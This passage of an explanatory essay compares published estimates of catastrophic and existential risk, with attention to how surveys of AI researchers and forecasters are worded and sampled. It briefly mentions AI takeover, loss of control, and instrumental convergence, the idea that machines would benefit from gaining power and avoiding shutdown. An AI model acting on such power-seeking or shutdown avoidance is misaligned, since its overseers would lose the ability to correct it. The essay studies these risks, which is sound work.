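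The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, with the $400 stake to go to charity. He and Rees set out their disagreement in a joint New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought that people take pessimists too seriously, and that any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. Rees answered that one sudden loss can erase many years of gradual improvement, and that new technology has made the worst possible losses larger. Rees has the better case on this last point, because a record compiled before a technology existed provides little evidence of how people will use it.

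Covid-19 was far more devastating than the event Rees had predicted, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But Rees and Pinker agreed that nobody could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and postponed the settlement. By June 2021 the leak theory had gained support, though most experts still favoured an animal origin, and the two men wrote that their bet "may never be settled". The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* expected Rees to pay, and called that the wrong result.

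The bet is a weak test of Rees's 50 percent estimate, whoever wins. A million people is about one in 7,800 of the world's population, and civilisation has survived a pandemic that killed many more. If Rees wins, it will show that biotechnology can cause a very large disaster, but not that it can bring down civilisation. A win for Pinker would prove little about the whole century, because at a constant risk of 0.7 percent a year there is an 88 percent chance of getting through eighteen years without the kind of setback Rees feared.

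### Posner's case without a number

Unlike Bostrom, who gave 25 percent, and Rees, who gave even odds, Posner offered no numerical estimate in *Catastrophe* (2004) but rated the risk "significant", according to Bostrom's 2009 summary. A number was hard to give because of his subject, which *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as events with extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities. A total would also have been of little use to him, because he wanted to know how much society should do about each danger.

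*The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a long review by a law professor at the University of Michigan, explains Posner's method. Posner sorted catastrophes into four groups and studied one example from each: asteroids for natural catastrophes, a particle accelerator accident for scientific accidents, global warming for unintended effects of productive activity, and bioterrorism for deliberate attacks. He used cost-benefit analysis, multiplying the loss from a disaster by its probability and comparing the result with the cost of preventing it. Posner thought this useful even when the probabilities were only wide bounds or slightly informed guesses.

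The method works best for asteroids. A disaster that kills 6 billion people once in 6 million years causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year it kills nobody. Parson puts the expected toll from asteroids of all sizes at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. A government can compare that figure with the toll from road accidents or disease when it decides how much to spend on telescopes.

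Posner's accelerator accident shows what happens when the probability is obscure. In this scenario, a collision creates a "strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that converts every nucleus it touches into more of the same, until the whole Earth is a dense ball about 100 metres across. Most experts regard this as vanishingly unlikely. Before a new collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, groups there and at the European laboratory CERN calculated upper limits on the risk, partly from the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon. Parson reports the limits, and multiplying them by a world population of 6 billion gives the expected deaths:

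| Upper limit on the risk | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, most pessimistic assumptions | 1 in 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Brookhaven, main estimate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| CERN | 1 in 500 million | 12 |
| Brookhaven, most optimistic assumptions | 1 in 500 billion | About 0.01 |

The highest figure is ten million times the lowest. The highest would justify closing the collider, and the lowest would justify almost no precautions. A writer for The Harvard Crimson lost several nights' sleep over Posner's figure of 600 expected deaths in a decade, which implies a probability of 1 in 10 million. The writer then asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether Posner's calculations were accurate, and they unanimously said no.

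Posner could avoid choosing a probability by running the calculation backwards, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the world spends $4 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of 6 billion people. Dividing the spending by the loss gives 1 in 150 million. If $4 million a year is enough to spend, the annual risk can be no higher than this, and anyone who thinks it is higher should want to spend more. People may find it easier to judge whether a risk is above or below 1 in 150 million than to name a figure. The method's weakness is its assumption that the money would remove the danger completely, when the next million dollars might achieve a great deal or nothing.

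Parson was persuaded that all four dangers deserve more attention, but he did not think Posner's framework had shown this. He found that Posner developed the framework thinly, applied it unevenly, and relied on a different ad hoc argument for each danger. He also called the book a mess of "nearly all half-baked" ideas, though he saw flashes of sharp intelligence every ten pages or so.

Posner (2008) returned to the subject in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, a chapter written after the Indian Ocean tsunami and the flooding of New Orleans. In the abstract, he still wrote of disasters with "a very low or unknown probability". He cited an official estimate that New Orleans had a 0.33 percent chance of such a flood each year, which adds up to almost 10 percent over thirty years. A risk that seems negligible to an official with a short term in office can therefore be serious over a lifetime.

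Posner gave AI almost no weight in 2004. Early in the book he retold the plot of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity, but according to Parson he quickly set aside superintelligent machines and self-replicating nanomachines because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter (2005) praised Posner's summary of the dangers to civilisation but was disappointed that he paid so little attention to AI.

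Distance in time is a weak reason for leaving AI out, since the worst effects of global warming were also decades away and Posner included them. People were already causing the warming, whereas the dangerous machines did not yet exist, but useful work on AI risk still seems to have been possible in 2004. Bostrom was arguing at the time that the order in which people develop technologies affects the danger, and Yudkowsky was already working on how to design a benevolent machine. Posner's method also does not require a high probability. For a loss of $600 trillion, a risk of 1 in 100 million per year justifies spending up to $6 million a year to remove it.

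## Later surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Bostrom and Rees each gave a personal estimate. Since 2008, researchers have also used set questionnaires to collect probabilities from groups of people, much as Michie did in 1972 with three words as the possible answers. In the largest survey to ask for such a figure, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, gave much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament, their median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38 percent.

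### Expert panels in 2026

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths today, which is still far from extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

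| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five in the two later columns and by more than twelve in the first. The forecasters' main reason was that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10 percent threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

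Each row gives the risk under one scenario, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent.

The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for AI alone. The institute then divided each person's AI figure by their figure for all causes. The median share for AI was about two thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress. Leslie's estimate lacked this breakdown, but even here the causes are hard to separate. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, one forecaster might blame AI and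 another might call it a pandemic.

Superforecasters gave higher estimates than experts for smaller disasters. They put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public.

LEAP's early results contained a reporting error. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic writing as titotal attributed the error to a question framed as a prediction about other people's judgements. Answers to such a question don't give forecasters' own probabilities, because a forecaster can expect many colleagues to hold a view and still think it wrong. The institute revised its report and its post.

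A second panel gave much higher estimates for a much milder event. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 AI risks, and the panel put all 24 above 5 percent. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, charts some of the estimates for 2025 to 2030 if AI companies continue on their current path. The highest was 21.5 percent for "dangerous AI capabilities", followed by 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons.

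These figures don't contradict LEAP's 1 percent for 2030. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports that the panel counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The financial threshold is low enough that single hurricanes have exceeded it.

Other recent results are harder to compare. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development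 of the most advanced systems. Researchers could hold that view about policy whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as coming soon, so most discussion relies on the 2023 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe that survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17 percent.

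Everyone received a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume it would exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

AI Impacts also asked each person one of three further questions, chosen at random. In the basic version, people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The third, used only in 2023, added a limit of the next 100 years to the basic wording.

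| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | |
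| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI Impacts showed each of the three versions of the extinction question to only some respondents, and about 95 percent of all respondents answered one of them. Critics saw the small numbers in some rows and mistakenly thought that most respondents had skipped the question.

The 2016 survey went to authors at two conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied. It included only the question about long-run impact, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent, the same as in both later surveys. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022. In 2019 another team asked authors from the same two conferences a similar question. Of the 2,652 contacted, 524 took part, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent.

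In a 2022 poll of researchers in computational linguistics, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The poll did not collect probability estimates, and only 327 of the 6,323 people in its target population took part.

### How wording changes the answers

Some answers in the table are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people who were asked about loss of control gave a higher median and mean. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

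The medians of 5 and 10 percent exaggerate the difference between answers to the two questions. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more was 47 percent for the basic question and 51 percent for the one about control. Because most people answer in round numbers, the median moves from 5 to 10 percent once that share reaches half.

The question about long-run impact produced the opposite anomaly, with answers lower than expected. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and they could count disasters other than extinction as "extremely bad." Both features should raise the estimates, but in 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9 percent, compared with 14 to 19 percent when the same pool of researchers answered the direct questions. The format may have lowered the estimates, since people who must divide 100 percent among five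 outcomes may assign less to the worst one. The answers can still be reconciled if some researchers expect AI below that level to cause the disaster, or don't consider disempowerment extremely bad.

Adding a 100-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5 percent and the mean was less than two percentage points lower. The researchers may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, which would fit their combined forecast of a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

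Their forecasts of dates also depended on the form of the question. Respondents put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named a year and asked for the probability. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

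None of the three direct questions separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts used the broader wording to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity's future, even if people survived. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other disasters. Headlines that call the figure a "risk of extinction" therefore overstate what the researchers answered.

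Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, found the largest known effect of wording in an experiment on college graduates. They gave some participants examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk from AI as "1 in X". These participants gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who received the ordinary question, a reduction that would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

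The experiment changed the examples and the response format together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe. Someone who has just read about lightning may give a number similar to the one they read, while someone filling in an empty box marked "%" may not consider numbers below 1.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant a tiny probability when they wrote 5 percent. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001 percent and wanted a whole number would probably enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10 percent or 50 percent, and it is unlikely that all of them were trying to give a tiny figure. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject, and had presumably encountered other examples of rare events, gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. These are good arguments, but AI Impacts has not reported trying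 the "1 in X" format on AI researchers, which would be a more direct test.

Two later studies reused the basic question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of it from the audience at a Harvard event, who chose from ranges instead of writing a number. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent and their median was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The effect of using ranges can't be isolated because the audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a qualification to the question, and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey.

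*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers from 241 language models made by 33 developers. Nearly all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers are not independent evidence about the risk, because the models were trained on text written by people, including text about the surveys of researchers and forecasters.

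### Why the mean is three times the median

In 2023, answers to the basic question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because answers can't fall below zero but can rise far above 5 percent. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent, their median would be 5 percent and their mean 16.4 percent. The two highest answers would account for nearly three quarters of that mean. Changing the 70 to 99 would raise the mean to 19.3 percent but leave the median at 5 percent.

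The median better describes typical opinion. The mean is more useful to a reader who has no idea which of the ten answers to trust, since a one-in-ten chance that the right answer is 70 percent adds 7 points to the risk. But it also gives great weight to anyone who answers carelessly or wants to make a point.

The median can also stay the same when the answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, while the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent because a smaller share of respondents gave high answers. The 2022 figures come from a much smaller sample, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

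### Who takes part

If the 85 percent who did not respond in 2023 all thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. The survey is informative only if the people who responded resemble those who didn't.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66 percent as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. These differences seem to have had little effect on the results. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, and 59 percent of the highly cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia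 were somewhat less likely to respond, and their median estimate of extinction risk was 10 percent, so a balanced sample might have shown slightly more concern.

A more serious worry is that people who fear AI are more willing to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts responds that its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. If sceptics had objected to the extinction questions, more of them should have dropped out.

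Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, while those who had thought about them a lot gave a median of 9 percent.

That comparison is the best evidence that the 5 percent figure was not due to researchers strongly worried about AI, but it can't show how those who ignored the email would have answered. In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't responded, and only twelve replied. Two said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems.

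Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Its critics say this focus distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the survey. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The team registered its analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so readers need not rely on this assurance.

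A rival survey reached a different conclusion by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the team's conclusion that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. AI Impacts criticises the survey for its 4 percent response rate and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

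The two surveys are compatible even without that criticism. An open-ended question shows what people think of first, and a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about something happening now. AI Impacts found the same priorities in 2023. Eighty-six percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of eleven possible problems.

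Some experts doubt that such probabilities mean much. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". AI Impacts agrees that its respondents' forecasts are unreliable. It argues that they are still worth collecting because every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and because the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

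### Superforecasters against experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts in fields related to existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and could then revise them. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts.

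Grace and colleagues list each group's median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', though the wide interval means that figure is uncertain. For extinction from all causes, the experts' median was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20 and 9 percent.

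Months of argument changed few minds, which is surprising because people usually have some reason to move towards the middle when they learn that equally well-informed people disagree with them. But each side could explain away the other's view. Superforecasters could say that people who already fear AI are the ones who become experts on its dangers. Experts could answer that a good record of forecasting elections and wars over a year or two is little evidence of an ability to forecast the effects of an unprecedented technology.

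*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, provides some evidence for the experts' answer. Only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining power and avoiding being switched off would be useful to machines with very different goals. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. But this could equally support the superforecasters, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read about the subject.

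Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is slight evidence for the lower estimates if the skill carries over to predicting events, but nobody has shown that it does for events this remote.

The experts in the tournament did better than the superforecasters on one short-range question, though both groups were too sceptical. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This is evidence about which group better understood the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would kill everyone.

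The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller and more intensive discussion among 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither side moved far towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

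The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance. The second question also covered more outcomes, so the longer period may explain only part of the agreement. Still, many sceptics evidently thought that AI could do humanity great harm, and doubted mainly that it would happen this century.

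### The surveys of 2012 to 2013 and 2008

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a short questionnaire sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts later used a very similar question.

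| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The overall mean of 18 percent depends heavily on who replied. People who attended conferences on general intelligence made up 42 percent of the sample and were the most worried. If each group had counted equally, the mean would have been 14 percent.

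Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, criticised the sample in MIT Technology Review in 2016 and polled fellows of the main American AI association instead. Most of the 80 who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and a quarter thought it would never come. He concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Etzioni was right about the sample, but his own poll asked only about the date and not about risk, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in the same magazine. They added that a danger more than 25 years away can still be worth worrying about.

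The Oxford survey of 2008 was the first of these to ask about extinction by AI separately from other causes. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave an informal questionnaire to participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in July of that year. For each danger, they asked for the probability that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

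| Danger | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons based on nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 percent. Participants rated AI among the least likely of these dangers to kill a million people, but tied for the most likely to kill everyone. Their median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction were the same, which suggests that they expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to kill everyone. They rated a natural pandemic as equally likely to kill a billion people, but a hundred times less likely to cause extinction.

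The conference attracted people who already took such dangers seriously, so its 5 percent estimate does not represent scientists in general. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, found higher medians of 20 and 30 percent for two differently worded questions. A commenter on that survey pointed out that the Oxford question was narrower, since it covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat their results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

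## Comparing the early figures with the later ones

Among the early estimates, only Leslie's have a close counterpart in the later ones. His 30 percent risk of extinction over five centuries comes to about 7 percent per century at a constant rate. The expert median for extinction from all causes in the 2022 tournament comes to about 8 percent per century. The other early figures differ from the later ones in the event, cause or time period they cover, and usually in more than one of these.

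### The estimates side by side

Individuals still publish estimates based on their own judgement, as Rees did. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as the next ten years. This estimate specifies an event, a cause and a time period, which few estimates from before 2005 did.

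| Source | Event | Cause | Horizon | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Machines take over human affairs | Intelligent machines | "Ultimate" | About half "negligible", most others "substantial" | Opinion poll |
| Gott, 1993 | Humanity ends | Any | 5,100 years | 2.5% | Argument from our position in history |
| Leslie, 1996, dangers alone | Human extinction, including replacement by computers | Any | Five centuries | 5% | Hazard survey with an overall judgement |
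| Leslie, 1996, final | The same | Any | Five centuries | 30% (book), 40% (article) | The same, raised by the doomsday argument |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Superintelligences treat people badly | AI, if superintelligences exist | None | 50% | Individual judgement |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Self-destruction before people merge with computers | Nuclear war and self-replicating technologies | One "pivotal century" | Below 50% | Individual judgement |
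| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | Any | None | At least 25% | Individual judgement |
| Rees, 2003 | A setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war | Any | To 2100 | At least 50% | Individual judgement |
| Posner, 2004 | Catastrophe | Any | None | "Significant" | Case studies |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction | Any | To 2100 | 19% | Opinion poll |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction | AI | To 2100 | 5% | Opinion poll |
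| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | Any | To 2100 | Superforecasters 1%, experts 6% | Structured tournament |
| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | AI | To 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% | Structured tournament |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI | 100 years | 5% | Opinion poll |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI | To 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid | Expert panel |
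| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | All humans die | AI | Ten years | Above 10% | Individual judgement |

The table lists no time horizon for Bostrom's 25 percent because his 2002 paper gave none. *The Future of Humanity* (2009) restated the figure as a minimum for "existential disaster in this century". Either Bostrom had that deadline in mind in 2002 or he added it later.

Few pairs of estimates match closely enough to compare:

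| Pair | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie and the 2022 tournament's all-causes figures | Yes, after converting the horizons | Both cover human extinction from any cause |
| Leslie and the Oxford survey's 19% | Yes, after converting the horizons | The same, though the survey's participants were attending a conference on global catastrophes |
| Rees and the tournament's question about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity | Roughly | The events may be similarly severe, but Rees set no death toll |
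| Yudkowsky in 1999 and the AI Impacts question about long-run impact | Roughly | Both assume that advanced machines exist, but people could be treated badly without the result being "extremely bad" |
| Michie's poll and the AI Impacts surveys | Roughly | Both asked computer scientists about machines, but Michie offered words and asked about takeover |
| Leslie and any figure for AI alone | Only as an upper limit | Leslie's figure includes every other danger |
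| Kurzweil and any later figure | No | None of the later surveys asked about reaching a merger with computers |

Rees looks more pessimistic than the tournament's participants. The experts put the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20 percent and the superforecasters put it at 9 percent, while Rees put the chance of a setback to civilisation at 50 percent or more. But his estimate could include milder disasters, since a nuclear war might wreck civilisation's main cities and still kill less than a tenth of the world's population.

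Much of today's discussion is no clearer about which event is being estimated. People who work on AI often quote their "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Scribner points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

### Converting the horizons

At a constant rate, the chances of surviving successive periods multiply, so if the risk over T years is R, then

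risk over t years = 1 − (1 − R)^(t/T)

Leslie's 30 percent corresponds to a risk per century of 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or 6.9 percent, and his 40 percent to 1 − 0.6^(1/5), or 9.7 percent. Dividing by five would give 6 and 8 percent, which are too low because humanity can die out in a later century only if it survived the earlier ones.

The formula also works for yearly risks. The bioethics news site BioEdge reports a suggestion that the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, which compounds to 9.5 percent over one century and 39 percent over five. The five-century figure is almost the same as the one in Leslie's article.

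| Estimate | As stated | Per century | Over five centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, dangers alone | 5% in 500 years | 1.0% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022, all causes | 1% in 78 years | 1.3% | 6% |
| Leslie, book | 30% in 500 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| Experts, 2022, all causes | 6% in 78 years | 7.6% | 33% |
| BioEdge | 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 39% |
| Leslie, article | 40% in 500 years | 9.7% | 40% |
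| Oxford survey, 2008, all causes | 19% in 92 years | 20% | 68% |
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | 10% in 10 years | 65% | 99.5% |

The superforecasters' estimates are close to Leslie's initial 5 percent, and the experts' are close to the 30 percent he reached in the book. This is partly coincidence. Leslie needed the doomsday argument to reach his higher figure, and he counted replacement by computers as extinction, which some of the forecasters may not have done. Still, his final figure, which sounds alarming over five centuries, is ordinary by the standards of the tournament's experts.

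The converted figures in the table all assume a constant rate of risk, though none of the people listed is known to have believed in one. The last row converts a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years into 65 percent per century. That would be far too high for someone who thinks the danger is greatest while the technology is new and that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives that period.

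The risk in Leslie's 30 percent could also be spread unevenly over time. If the underlying rate of risk halved every century, the first century would carry a risk of 16.8 percent and the fifth 1.1 percent. If the rate doubled every century, the first would carry 1.1 percent and the fifth 16.8 percent. Without an assumption about how the rate changes, the first century's risk could be anything from zero to the full 30 percent. Leslie's remarks suggest an uneven pattern, since he treated computers as a danger of the near future but thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away.

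Later forecasters also expected the yearly risk from AI to change over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's answers imply that, if AI progresses rapidly, the risk of AI catastrophe would be about 0.2 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1 percent a year after that.

A converted all-causes figure is only an upper limit for AI, because the risk from AI cannot exceed the total. Leslie's figure therefore implies at most 6.9 percent per century for AI, assuming a constant rate. Multiplying that limit by the 2026 panel's median shares for AI, about 30 percent with slow progress and two thirds with rapid progress, would give 2 to 5 percent per century. That range would be weak evidence of what Leslie thought in 1996, when he listed more than twenty dangers and gave AI part of one paragraph.

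### How reviewers rate the methods

Leslie surveyed hazards and then made an overall judgement to reach his 5 percent. He raised that figure using the doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument from our position in history. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated trends, which gave dates for machines rather than probabilities of disaster. Michie and AI Impacts polled opinion, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured tournament in which people argued and revised their answers.

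Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it measures and reports doubt. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can use it, and utility is how much it helps with policy and communication. These are their ratings for the methods closest to those in the first table:

| Method | Examples | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
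|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Gott; Leslie's shift from 5% | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
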